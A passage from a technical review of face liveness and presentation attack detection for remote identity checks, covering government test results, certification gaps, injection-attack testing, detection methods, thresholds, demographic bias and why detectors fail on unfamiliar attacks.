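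Expensive attacks were not always the most successful. The department sorts attacks into three classes. According to Facephi, a vendor in an earlier test, class A covers prints and still pictures on screens, class B covers paper masks and replayed video, and class C covers attacks that need specialised hardware and a large investment. In the rally, Aware's passive system blocked every class C attack, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. But Paravision's was the only passive system within the threshold for missed attacks, so Aware's must have missed too many of the cheaper ones. Identy.io says that several systems were vulnerable even to class A.

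The earlier test divided recorded and live samples in the same way. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that 661 volunteers took selfies for it. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that two of 15 passive systems missed no attacks. One of them rejected too many real users on one of three phones, and the other did so on all three. No passive system had a perfect score in the rally, but the products and attacks may have changed between the tests, so this doesn't show that passive detection has become worse.

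### Why a certified product can still do badly

Before they entered the rally, Paravision and Identy.io had both missed no attacks and rejected no real users in iBeta tests. In the rally, Paravision's software missed 1.7 per cent of attacks and Identy.io's rejected up to 6 per cent of real users, though both were among the best performers. Because the rally used aliases, outsiders can't tell how many of the weaker systems also held certificates.

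One explanation is that the rally used different attack instruments. The earlier deepfake tests were an extreme case, since Li and colleagues got past a certified German product in more than 80 per cent of attempts. Another explanation is that vendors can choose a stricter setting for certification than their customers will tolerate. A product that is allowed to reject 15 per cent of real users can treat every doubtful picture as an attack.

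Ordinary changes in lighting and equipment matter too. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on real users only. Eight were already in use in 2024. The vendors claimed that all nine could detect highly sophisticated attacks, and had set them to reject about 1 per cent of real users. In September 2024, 634 volunteers took pictures with three models of phone, some in office lighting and some in near darkness, both with help from staff, and others in good light with an app that took the picture automatically.

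| Conditions | Systems that rejected under 3% on every phone, of 9 | Rejections predicted for a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff help | 7 | 1.4% |
| Good light, automatic capture | 4 | 2.8% |
| Low light, staff help | 1 | 5.4% |

Averages hide how badly some systems failed. One system rejected nobody in office light but 66 per cent of people in low light on an iPhone 14. On a Samsung Galaxy S22 in low light, it rejected only 4 per cent. Another system rejected 44 per cent of people on the Samsung in good light. A test on one phone in a well-lit laboratory, such as the one in Borgstrom's letter, would not reveal such differences.

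The study included no attacks, but its results still matter for security. Howard and colleagues point out that real users vastly outnumber attackers, so an operator who gets complaints may loosen the settings. Loosening them for everyone will also make the product miss more attacks in good light, where it had worked well.

### Testing injection attacks

None of these PAD certificates covers false video that bypasses the camera. The European specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, provides a separate framework for testing against such attacks. It defines an attack type as a combination of an injection method and a species of instrument.

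Suppose a laboratory tries two methods with three instruments, making 50 attempts with each combination, and gets these numbers of successes:

| Method | Stolen video | Live face swap | Animated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| False camera | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaced video stream | 30 | 6 | 1 |

The product detects the false camera whatever it shows, but it doesn't detect a replaced stream. Its only defence then is to analyse the picture, which works well against animated photographs and badly against genuine footage of the victim. The pooled success rate of 37 in 300, or 12 per cent, would not show either fact. A vendor with these results should secure the stream before buying a better deepfake detector.

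The specification also calls for tests with real users, but it excludes presentation attacks, so a cautious buyer needs a certificate for those too. It doesn't evaluate cryptographic mechanisms such as protected hardware, so a pass is no evidence that the keys a device uses to sign its video are safe. It also excludes fakes that a product rejects only for poor image quality.

iBeta has sold tests against the specification since June 2026, while the planned international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in draft. The European document itself is provisional. CEN, the European standards body, published it in November 2024 for an initial three years, and after two years its members are to comment on whether it should become a full European Standard. National bodies also republish the text under their own numbers and dates. The Slovenian version is dated February 2025, for example, but is identical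 to the 2024 text, so a later date in a national catalogue doesn't by itself mean a new edition.

Government tests are beginning to cover synthetic media too. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reported in September that the Department of Homeland Security was extending its rally to cover both and adding a scheme for sharing deepfake data. How much the new round reveals about injection will depend on whether the testers bypass the camera and feed the deepfakes directly into the system, or only play them on a screen in front of the camera.

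### Attackers who adapt to the product

A laboratory working through a fixed list presents each instrument a planned number of times, whereas a criminal who fails can change the lighting, move the photograph closer or try a different screen, and keep whatever works. ISO recognises that attackers will look for any weakness, and its standard has a section on repeated testing to find effective instruments. But a tester with eight hours for 150 attacks and 50 genuine presentations has less than two and a half minutes for each, which leaves little time to experiment.

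Small changes to how an attack is staged can greatly affect whether it is detected. In Cao and colleagues' experiments with coloured lamps, PAD detected most printed photographs in ordinary light but missed nearly all of them under the most effective arrangement of lamp and camera. A laboratory that listed "printed photograph" as one species and tested it only in ordinary light would have missed the weakness. That research detector was weaker than commercial products, but NIST found a similar problem in software from dozens of developers when it tested zoomed-in pictures.

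iBeta's Level 3 comes closer to a real attack, because its testers have time to plan each attempt and tailor the conditions to the product. Researchers who attack working services, as Li and colleagues and Lavermicocca and colleagues did, go further still, since no vendor has agreed the list of attacks with them. Exercises of this kind show whether a determined person can get in at all. They are less useful for estimating how often an attack works, because the researchers keep changing it until it succeeds.

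The European specification lets evaluators describe such attacks by more than their success rate. They rate the time, expertise, equipment and product knowledge an attack requires, and how easily the attacker can obtain the product and the victim's biometric data. They consider the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of exploiting it. An expert might need weeks to discover a weakness that others can then exploit in minutes with ready-made software, such as the Android toolkit that Cybernews found.

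## How does a detector tell a live face from a fake?

Presentation attack detection (PAD) depends on physical differences between a living face and an imitation. Paper reflects light differently from skin, a photograph has no depth, and a mask has no pulse. But each kind of imitation reproduces some properties of a face, so every cue works against some imitations and fails against others. Ming, Visani and colleagues (2020) reviewed more than 50 methods for ordinary cameras in *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* and knew of none that could handle every type of attack.

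### Surface texture and colour

A photograph of a printed portrait loses some of the original detail and picks up marks such as ink dots. According to *Learning deep forest with multi-scale Local Binary Pattern features for face anti-spoofing* (2019), the copy also contains less colour information than the original.

A detector from 2004 measured how much fine detail a picture contained and rejected pictures with too little. It worked only against small, coarse prints, because larger or sharper ones kept enough detail to pass.

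Local binary patterns (LBP) describe the arrangement of the detail instead. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) found that LBP had received more attention than any other hand-designed texture method. For each pixel, the program compares the eight neighbours with the centre and writes 1 for a neighbour at least as bright and 0 for a darker one. Take this patch of brightness values:

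$$\begin{pmatrix}90&120&130\\80&\mathbf{100}&125\\70&95&110\end{pmatrix}$$

Clockwise from the top left, the neighbours are 90, 120, 130, 125, 110, 95, 70 and 80. Comparing each with 100 gives the digits 01111000, which as a binary number is 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 = 120. If a lamp brightens all nine pixels by 20 levels, the code stays at 120. If an ink dot darkens the top right pixel from 130 to 96, the digits become 01011000 and the code falls to 88.

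A single code can't show whether a face is fake, since an eyelash could cause the same change. The detector therefore counts how often each code occurs across the face, and a classifier trained on real and fake faces learns which mixtures of codes suggest an attack. The first PAD method to use LBP at several scales, in 2011, shrank each face to 64 by 64 pixels. Eight neighbours allow 256 codes, and in 58 of them the digits change between 0 and 1 at most twice around the circle, as in 01111000. The method counted each of those 58 separately and all the others together, which makes 59 counts. It did this for nine overlapping regions of the face, then included counts for larger neighbourhoods, for a total of 833 numbers per picture.

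LBP does not measure how much brighter one pixel is than another, so it can miss the loss of contrast that copying often causes. *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection in Face Recognition* (2026) describes a variant that records contrast as well as pattern.

Texture analysis can detect prints, replays and crude masks from a single picture. It is weakest against high-quality masks whose surface closely imitates skin. Some detectors also look around the face for the edge of a sheet or the hand holding it, but an attacker can keep both out of view, as NIST's zoomed-in pictures showed.

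### Interference patterns from screens

A screen is a grid of small lights, and a camera sensor is a grid of light detectors. If the two grids have nearly the same spacing in the image, they move in and out of alignment and produce bands called moiré. For example, if the screen's rows fall 1.05 sensor pixels apart, 20 rows cover 21 pixels, so the grids realign and the bands repeat every 21 pixels.

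*A Survey on Deep Learning-based Face Anti-Spoofing* (Huang, Chong and colleagues, 2024) describes these patterns as invisible to the human eye. Software can still find them with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a picture repeats at each spacing. Regular bands produce a sharp peak, while the irregular texture of skin does not.

Moiré is good evidence of a screen, but its absence is only weak evidence of a live face. Prints and masks have no pixel grid, and the camera may not resolve the grid of a very fine screen.

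### Depth from an ordinary camera

An ordinary camera doesn't measure distance, but movement can reveal it, because nearby objects shift further across the picture than distant ones:

$$\text{shift}=\frac{\text{focal length}\times\text{sideways movement}}{\text{distance}}$$

Suppose a phone camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 2 centimetres sideways. A nose 30 centimetres away shifts by 67 pixels in the image, and ears 42 centimetres away shift by 48. If the phone is filming a flat photograph 30 centimetres away, the nose and ears both shift by 67 pixels.

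A program can measure such shifts by optical flow, which tracks how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. A 2005 method applied this to the small head turns that people make without thinking. According to Ming and colleagues, it detected even photographs bent around a cylinder. Spectacles could cause errors, because they sit close to the camera but partly cover the outer face. The method also missed most replayed videos, since they show a real head turning. Moving the phone is a better test for replays, because the recorded head can't respond to the phone's new position. But a mask with the right shape will pass either test.

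### Movement and response to a challenge

People blink 15 to 30 times a minute, and a camera recording 15 frames a second can capture at least two frames of each blink. A 2007 detector looked for eyes that went from open to closed and back to open. It stopped ordinary photographs but not replays or cut-outs.

Waiting for a natural blink also takes longer than asking the user to blink. If someone blinks 15 times a minute at random moments, a two-second recording will contain no blink about 61 per cent of the time.

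Another 2007 method prompted people to say random digits, then used the motion around the mouth to read their lips. It stopped most replays, because the recorded person was saying something else, but a photograph with the mouth cut out could defeat it. Ming and colleagues predicted in 2020 that sophisticated deepfakes would also defeat it, and Li and colleagues' tests of commercial services two years later supported this.

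### The pulse in skin colour

Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood under the skin, and so the amount of light the skin absorbs. The difference is too small for most people to see, but an ordinary camera can record it. Researchers call this measurement remote photoplethysmography, or rPPG.

A single pixel is too noisy to show the pulse. Suppose a heartbeat changes the skin's brightness by 0.2 levels out of 255, while random noise changes each pixel by about 4 levels. Averaging 10,000 pixels reduces the noise to about 4/√10,000, or 0.04 levels, so the pulse stands out.

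The detector calculates this average for every frame, usually for red, green and blue separately. It filters out changes that are too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat, then measures how strongly the remaining signal repeats at each frequency:

$$P(f)=\left|\sum_t g(t)\,e^{-2\pi i f t}\right|^2$$

Here *g*(*t*) is the filtered average at time *t*, and *P* is large when *g* rises and falls *f* times a second. A heart beating 72 times a minute produces a peak in *P* at 1.2 beats a second. With ten seconds of video, a detector can separate rhythms about 6 beats a minute apart, but with two seconds it can separate only those about 30 apart. Pulse detection therefore needs a longer recording than texture analysis.

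A flickering lamp or a nodding head can produce a false rhythm. A 2016 method checks whether several parts of the face share the same rhythm and gives more weight to the parts with a clear signal. Another, from 2017, also measures the background to subtract changes in the room's lighting.

Photographs and most masks have no pulse, although very thin masks may let some of the wearer's pulse signal through. The main weakness of pulse detection is a good replay, which reproduces the colour changes of the living person in the recording. One design therefore uses the pulse to reject photographs and masks, then checks texture to detect replays.

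### Reflection of controlled light

Coloured flashes from a phone's screen, which some services use to expose recordings, can also reveal the shape of a face. Let *r* be the share of light that a point on the face reflects, *A* the room light, *L* the light from the phone and *g* the share of *L* that reaches the point. The camera records

$$I=r(A+gL)$$

Subtracting two frames taken under different screen light cancels out the room light and leaves *rg*(*L*<sub>1</sub> − *L*<sub>2</sub>), a picture lit only by the phone's screen. The screen lights a flat photograph almost evenly, but it lights the nose of a real face more than the sides of the cheeks, which are angled away from it.

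The method works less well in bright sunlight, which makes the phone's light hard to measure. A mask with realistic shape and reflectance could also fool it, as could software that adds the right colours to a live video.

### Detectors that learn their own cues

Most recent detectors are neural networks trained on labelled pictures of live faces and attacks. For each picture, the network gives a probability *p* that the face is live, and training reduces the loss

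$$L=-\big[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where *y* is 1 for a live face and 0 for an attack. If the network gives a live face a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gives the same face 0.1, the loss is 2.30, so training corrects it much more strongly.

A network trained with only one label per picture can use anything that separates live faces from fakes, including the fingers holding a tablet. Pixel-wise supervision makes this harder because the network has to classify every region of the picture as live or fake, for example all 196 squares of a 14 by 14 grid. Marcel reports that a network trained this way outperformed LBP and general measures of image quality.

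Developers can also train the network to produce a depth map from an ordinary picture. The target map is a face-shaped relief for a live person and a flat surface for a print or screen. This teaches the network to detect signs of depth, but doesn't help much with masks, which have real depth. Huang and colleagues describe other networks that learn to estimate the pulse, surface reflections or moiré patterns.

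A network can also analyse several frames in order, which reveals movement but takes more computing power. In *Flow Augmentation and Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), Jabbar, Ibrahim and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit without the extra computation. They trained a large "teacher" network on single frames and the optical flow between each frame and the next, then trained a small "student" network to reproduce the teacher's outputs from the single frame alone. The student has 3.46 million parameters, compared with the teacher's 14.29 million, and processes 52 frames a second on a small computer made for devices such as robots and cameras.

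Khan (2026), in *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators*, designed a network with 3.6 million parameters to detect fakes from single frames. While an ordinary convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, Khan's creates a different filter for each location based on what the picture shows there, so it can treat a shiny forehead differently from the edge of a print.

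The table gives the average of the share of attacks missed and the share of real people rejected.

| Collection | Attacks included | Khan's network | Jabbar and colleagues' student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay-Attack (2012) | Prints and screens | 0% | 0% |
| Replay-Mobile (2016) | Prints and screens | 0% | 0% |
| OULU-NPU (2017) | Prints and screens | 0.44% | 0.35% |
| ROSE-Youtu (2018) | Prints, screens and paper masks | 0.82% | 0.81% |
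| SiW-Mv2 (2022) | 14 types, including make-up and silicone masks | 3.11% | 5.78% |

The older collections are now too easy to show which of the good detectors is better. On OULU-NPU, the student model missed 0.14 per cent of attacks and rejected 0.56 per cent of genuine recordings. If the number of videos in the test set is proportional to its 20 people, that is about two of 1,440 attacks and two of 360 genuine recordings.

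SiW-Mv2 is more informative, and Khan's network did better on it, although its error rate varied by about a percentage point between training runs. Jabbar and colleagues tested a network trained without optical flow, which had an error rate of 6.11 per cent, so learning from the teacher helped the student only slightly. A single frame contains no movement, so the student can't be detecting motion. At most, the teacher helped it find more useful signs in the face's appearance.

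Both studies tested each network on people who were not in its training data, but the test images came from collections with the same cameras and attack methods as the training data. Detectors usually do much worse on a collection they were not trained on, and most passive products in the 2025 government rally missed too many attacks.

### What extra sensors add

Some devices measure depth directly. In structured light, a projector casts a known pattern of dots, and a camera beside it measures how far each dot has shifted. Dots on the nose shift by a different amount from dots on the ears because they land at a different distance. A time-of-flight sensor measures how long light takes to reach the face and return:

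$$d=\frac{ct}{2}$$

Here *d* is the distance, *c* the speed of light and *t* the time taken. For a face 30 centimetres away, the round trip takes about 2 billionths of a second. A difference of 1 centimetre in depth changes that by only 67 trillionths of a second, so the sensor needs very precise timing. Either sensor can easily distinguish a face from a flat print or screen.

Infrared cameras can help reveal what a surface is made of. In near-infrared light, just beyond visible red, screens look almost uniformly dark, and Marcel explains that many printed inks should barely show. Short-wave infrared has longer wavelengths, and at around 1,450 nanometres it separates skin from other materials particularly well. Marcel reports that short-wave infrared, or a combination of ordinary and near-infrared pictures, can identify most attacks. Thermal cameras measure heat, and even the average temperature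 of different parts of the face helps detect simpler prints and masks. Detecting make-up takes a more precise temperature map because the face underneath is warm.

Attackers can still deceive a system that has extra sensors. In 2017, a mask was shown unlocking an iPhone X, which has a depth sensor and an infrared camera. A mask can have the same three-dimensional shape as the face it copies, so measuring depth more accurately may not expose it. To detect such a mask, a system must examine its material or check for signs of life.

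Cost is the other limitation, since a bank with remote customers has to work with the phones they already own.

### One set of scores, two thresholds

A detector usually gives each picture a score and accepts those above a threshold. Suppose a higher score means that the face looks more alive, and the detector gives ten real people and ten attacks these scores:

- **Real people:** 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.76, 0.68, 0.57, 0.42
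- **Attacks:** 0.74, 0.62, 0.48, 0.39, 0.31, 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05

| Threshold | Attacks accepted | APCER | Real people rejected | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 stops one more attack but rejects two more real people. Only a detector that better separates real faces from fakes could reduce both errors at once.

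Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the test results, because picking the best one afterwards makes the detector look better than it is. In *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020), for example, the experimenters chose the threshold that rejected 1 per cent of real people in one set of data, then measured both error rates on another.

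A system can also combine the PAD score with the matcher's score and apply one threshold to the result. In an example from Marcel, four matchers used alone accepted between 88.5 and 95.0 per cent of attacks. Adding PAD scores reduced this to between 2.6 and 5.7 per cent. The figures show how much PAD can add to a matcher, but the method dates from 2014, so they don't measure how well current products perform.

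### Passive or active?

Active checks, which usually ask the user to blink or move, take more time and effort than passive ones.

The US Department of Homeland Security compared six active and 15 passive systems in the 2024 test that preceded its rally. The active checks took between 22 and nearly 40 seconds on average, according to Biometric Update. Eleven of the passive systems analysed a single image in under five seconds, not counting the time to take it, and the other four used ten-second videos.

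Active checks also rejected more real people. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that active systems accepted between 41 and 94 per cent of genuine users, with a median of 85 per cent, whereas the median passive system made no errors. The gap is partly due to a harder test, because only the active systems were exposed to mistakes by live users.

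The active systems failed for 9 per cent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent of those aged 46 and over. The published results don't include an explanation for the difference. Older users may have had more trouble following the instructions, or the software may have been worse at recognising their movements.

Active checks can exclude people for other reasons. Someone with a stiff neck or facial paralysis may be unable to make the required movement, and someone with poor eyesight may miss a written instruction. Flashing colours require no movement but may be unsafe for people with photosensitive epilepsy. A service that uses active checks needs another way for these people to prove who they are.

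This extra effort did not guarantee better security. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack in the test. Better design can also reduce the burden. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that checks by Identy.io's system in the 2025 rally took about 18 seconds and satisfied 96.3 per cent of users. In the earlier test, satisfaction with active systems ranged from 70 to 92 per cent.

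A passive check is a sensible default for low-risk uses if it stops the likely attacks in tests. A bank might add an active check only when the passive check's result is doubtful or the transaction is large, so most customers would never have to do one.

### Differences between groups of people

*Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile, 2026) cites evidence that darker skin reflects 30 to 50 per cent less light than lighter skin in standard conditions. This can leave a camera with less information about texture. A detector's training data may also include too few people with darker skin.

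Ntung and colleagues trained two networks on African and East Asian faces only, then tested them on Central Asian faces. ResNet18 is a convolutional network, which builds its answer from local patterns. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and compares every patch with all the others. ResNet18 rejected 10.44 per cent of real Central Asian people, while DeiT-S rejected 2.89 per cent.

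Most of ResNet18's errors seem to come from its threshold. It missed almost no attacks in this test, so a more lenient threshold would have rejected fewer real people. When the threshold was set so that both kinds of error were equally common, the error rate was 1.90 per cent for ResNet18 and 0.86 per cent for DeiT-S. The transformer was still better, but by much less than in the headline comparison. A threshold that works for the groups in the training data can evidently be too strict for another group, even when the network separates that group's real faces from attacks quite well.

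DeiT-S's error rates differed only slightly between the two groups it had trained on. It rejected 0.73 per cent of real African people and 0.47 per cent of real East Asian people, and missed 0.60 per cent of attacks in both groups. But Ntung and colleagues had adjusted the contrast and brightness of the pictures according to each person's labelled ethnicity. A working service would not normally have that label, so the gap might be larger in practice. The researchers also claim 83 per cent less bias than an earlier LBP detector, but they compare a gap in average error rates with a gap in accuracy, which are different measures.

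Such tests are still uncommon. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) notes that most public PAD collections don't record people's demographics, so researchers can't use them to measure differences between groups. In the Homeland Security test, active systems showed no consistent gaps by gender, race or skin tone. For each demographic characteristic, one or two of the 15 passive systems had significant gaps.

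Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, tested five complete products on 3,991 people in the United States, who used their own phones. One product rejected 15.8 per cent of genuine users overall, but it rejected Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones at rates above 21.3 per cent, the most that chance could plausibly explain. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than other users. Two products showed no significant gaps between groups, although the test could have missed differences of a few percentage points. The fifth rejected 53.1 per cent of genuine users.

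These rejections could have come from the camera software, the document check, the matcher or PAD. A vendor that wants to fix such a gap first has to record which component rejected each person, because retraining the PAD network won't help people the matcher rejected.

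## Why do detectors miss attacks they were not trained on?

A detector learns whatever separates live faces from fakes in its training data, even if it has nothing to do with spoofing. Suppose a laboratory films 1,000 live faces in one office and 1,000 printed photographs in another, where the walls are slightly yellower. A network could classify all of these recordings correctly by wall colour or by skin texture, so training gives it no reason to use skin texture. If it relies on wall colour, it will do no better than chance when a customer takes a selfie in a third office.

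Developers can crop out the walls, but the camera, lamps, printer and file compression also leave marks on the image of the face. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *DIME* that a detector may rely on such marks and then fail in real use, where those marks are absent.

*Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates two causes of failure. One is a change in recording conditions, such as a new phone, which alters how both live faces and fakes appear. The other is a new kind of attack, such as a mask when the detector was trained only on prints and screens. Correcting for new recording conditions may not help the detector catch a new kind of attack.

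### Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth

The standard test uses four research datasets from 2012 to 2017: CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack, MSU-MFSD and OULU-NPU. Researchers train a detector on three and test it on the fourth, leaving out each dataset in turn. They usually report the average of two error rates, the share of attacks missed and the share of real people rejected. Random guessing gives an average of 50 per cent. The figures below are this average or a closely related measure, unless otherwise stated.

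The detector in *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) had errors of 0.17 to 2.92 per cent on OULU-NPU when trained on other recordings from the same dataset, but 7.77 per cent when trained on three other datasets instead.

The gap is much wider for detectors that train on only one dataset. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested several in this way:

| Detector | Approach | Error on the same dataset | Error on the other three |
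|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPixBiS | Judges each region of the picture | 3.4% | 43.1% |
| FSFM-FAS | Learns from unlabelled faces first | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| FoundPAD, larger version | Adapts a general image model | 8.2% | 32.6% |
| FLIP-MCL | Uses written descriptions as a guide | 0.7% | 22.9% |

A detector's low error on familiar data is a poor predictor of its error on other data. When trained on one dataset, DeepPixBiS beat FoundPAD on that dataset but did little better than guessing on the others.

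Results also depend on which data researchers use to set the threshold. Suppose live faces score about 0.8 on familiar cameras and attacks about 0.3, so the developer sets the threshold at 0.55. If a new camera lowers every score by 0.3, live faces score about 0.5 and the detector rejects them, even though its scores still separate them from attacks. A researcher who sets the threshold on the test data will not notice this problem. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold that way, whereas Yu and colleagues, for the models they tested themselves, used only data from the training side, which is closer to what a bank has to do.

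Another limitation of the standard test is that all four datasets consist mostly of prints and replays, so leaving one out changes the cameras and rooms much more than the attacks. *From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) also uses a harder test, training on one dataset and testing on eleven others.

### An unfamiliar mask

*Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* tests a new type of attack that uses masks with a face printed on stretchable nylon. The researchers bought 28 of these masks from a seller on Etsy. Twenty-five people wore them, sometimes on the back of the head, and the researchers also put them on three mannequins. They filmed the attacks with an iPhone 11 Pro and compared the resulting 51,218 images with 3,760 images of 100 real people.

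They then ran five existing detectors without retraining them. Each detector came in four versions, each trained on a different set of three public datasets. The table gives each detector's average equal error rate across its four versions, along with its published result on the standard test if Feng and colleagues or Ibrahim and colleagues list one.

| Detector | Standard test | Person, front | Person, back of head | Mannequin, front | Mannequin, back of head |
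|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 11.57% | 1.95% | 6.28% | 6.66% | 6.23% |
| DGUA | Not listed | 3.39% | 4.43% | 4.15% | 3.39% |
| FLIP | 3.01% | 9.07% | 5.89% | 15.67% | 14.87% |
| LMFD | 13.47% | 12.57% | 9.19% | 12.51% | 11.12% |
| GACD | 6.52% | 17.41% | 28.40% | 20.00% | 20.18% |

How well a detector did on the standard test did not predict how well it caught the masks. GACD did better than CF on the standard test but much worse on every kind of nylon attack. Its results also varied so much between versions that a developer's choice of training data could determine whether it worked at all. DGUA was the most consistent. When set to miss 5 per cent of the masks, it rejected 3.1 to 3.8 per cent of real images in all four scenarios.

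Unfamiliar masks therefore don't defeat every detector. But an equal error rate is measured at a threshold chosen on the test data, so a product with a fixed threshold could do worse. The images also come from one model of phone and only 28 masks, 26 of them showing men. The experiment did not include a matcher, so it doesn't show how often such a mask would pass for the person printed on it.

Another way to test a detector on new attacks is to remove one type of attack from the training data and then test on that type. Ibrahim and colleagues did this for each of the 14 types in SiW-Mv2, and the average error was 4.31 per cent. The error was zero on paper masks and 0.38 per cent on silicone masks, but 9.88 per cent on prints and 19.62 per cent on novelty glasses. Even a cheap, old attack can evidently be hard to recognise if the training data lack it.

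The same detector averaged 9.09 per cent on the standard test, where the attacks were mostly familiar but the recording conditions were new. The two tests use different data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing the camera and room can harm detection at least as much as changing the attack instrument.

### Making the features independent of the dataset

If a network uses marks left by a particular dataset, one remedy is to penalise it for doing so. Developers add a second network that tries to tell which dataset each picture came from, using only the features that the detector has extracted. They then train the detector to reduce

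$$L=L_{\text{live or fake}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{which dataset}}$$

The first term is the detector's ordinary loss. The second is the other network's loss, which grows when that network predicts the wrong dataset, so the detector does best with features that reveal whether a face is live but not which dataset the picture came from. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

A 2019 method of this kind, MADDG, had an average error rate of 23.07 per cent on the standard test. SSDG, from 2020, reduced this to 11.29 per cent. It trained the network to represent live faces from different datasets similarly, but kept the fakes separate because prints and replays differ. In 2024, GACD, which Feng and colleagues list as GAC-FAS, reached 6.52 per cent by optimising for a solution that suits all the training datasets.

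These methods need several training datasets to compare. GACD's error roughly doubled when it was trained on only MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack, rising from 8.20 to 16.91 per cent on CASIA-FASD and from 8.60 to 17.88 per cent on OULU-NPU. With the same training data, a version of SSDG had errors above 30 per cent on both test sets.

Jiang and colleagues make the more basic objection that such methods assume future attacks will be of the same types as those in the training data. GACD's results on nylon masks fit this criticism, since a feature that detects prints in every dataset may still be useless against cloth masks.

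### Learning only what live faces look like

Nobody can collect every possible fake, so some developers train on live faces alone and treat anything unusual as an attack. Early versions either fitted a statistical distribution to live faces, or trained a network to reconstruct live faces and rejected any face it reconstructed badly.

The weakness is that a live face can look unusual too. If all the training faces came from good cameras, a live face photographed with a cheap phone may fall outside the normal range. Some methods create artificial fakes by sampling points around the live faces, but Jiang and colleagues explain that a change of camera can leave those points in the wrong place.

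Jiang and colleagues' own method starts from a model that links pictures with text. It learns one set of text-like prompts that lie close to live faces, and several others that lie far from them and represent unseen attacks. Two constraints keep the attack prompts different from one another and loosely related to information about spoofing from a language model. They report better results than earlier methods on nine datasets, although their training data contained no fakes and came from a single dataset.

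Ibrahim and colleagues chose a compromise. Their detector, DINOFAS, measures how far a face's features *z* lie from a learned central point *c* for live faces, but it also trains on fakes:

$$d=\left\lVert\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{c}{\lVert c\rVert}\right\rVert$$

Training pulls live faces to within a distance of about 0.5 and pushes fakes beyond about 1.6. These distances correspond to angles of about 29 and 106 degrees between vectors. A separate branch learns to classify the type of attack without changing the shared features.

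The full design had the 9.09 per cent error on the standard test. With only the loss based on the central point, the error was 14.16 per cent, worse than the 10.85 per cent for the same underlying image model with an ordinary live-or-fake classifier. The gain therefore came from combining the parts, and the experiment is only weak evidence that modelling live faces is enough by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues also compared many design choices on these four datasets, so the best result may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

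### Starting from a large pretrained model

A network trained only on spoofing videos learns from footage of few people, shot with few cameras. A pretrained model has already learned to represent texture, shape and light from a very large collection of ordinary pictures. Developers then fine-tune it (train it further) on live and fake faces.

Many use a method called low-rank adaptation. It leaves each large table of learned numbers, *W*, unchanged and adds the product of two small tables:

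$$W'=W+BA$$

If *W* has 768 rows and 768 columns, and *B* and *A* have a shared dimension of 8, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. The model keeps most of the effects of its earlier training, and a small dataset is less likely to overwrite them. Some adaptation is still necessary. Ibrahim and colleagues found that DINOv3, a general image model, had an error of 24.62 per cent without adaptation and 10.85 per cent with it.

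Feng and colleagues compared 15 pretrained models on the standard test. The average AUC ranged from 0.766 for the weakest to 0.963 for a version of DINOv2, which had learned from unlabelled images. The detector they built on that model had an average error of 7.63 per cent. Its advantage over earlier methods was clearer with only two training datasets. Its error was then 8.29 per cent on CASIA-FASD and 12.11 per cent on OULU-NPU, compared with about 15 per cent on each for the best earlier methods.

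Models that link pictures with text do even better on the standard test. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, FLIP had an average error of 3.01 per cent and I-FAS 1.33 per cent, although I-FAS is much larger, with 3.1 billion parameters against 87 million for their own detector. These results were obtained under favourable conditions. When Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues trained the strongest version of FLIP on one dataset and kept the same threshold for the others, its error was 22.9 per cent.

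Pretraining on faces may help more than pretraining on general images. Yu and colleagues' model, DIME, learned from 20 million face images, in pairs showing the same person. The model had to reconstruct hidden parts of both images, with an extra penalty if the difference between its reconstructions did not resemble the difference between the originals. This training focuses the model on small changes in a face instead of the features that identify its owner.

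DIME's largest version had an average error of 5.43 per cent on the standard test, while four general models had errors of 14.79 to 16.97 per cent. Part of the gap comes from training on faces and part from the training method. In a comparison on the same face images, ordinary reconstruction gave an error of 11.32 per cent and DIME's method gave 8.11 per cent. Fine-tuning also matters. DINOv3 had the lowest error of the four general models, at 14.79 per cent, but Ibrahim and colleagues got 10.85 per cent from a smaller version of it.

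### Sixteen language models and thirty image encoders

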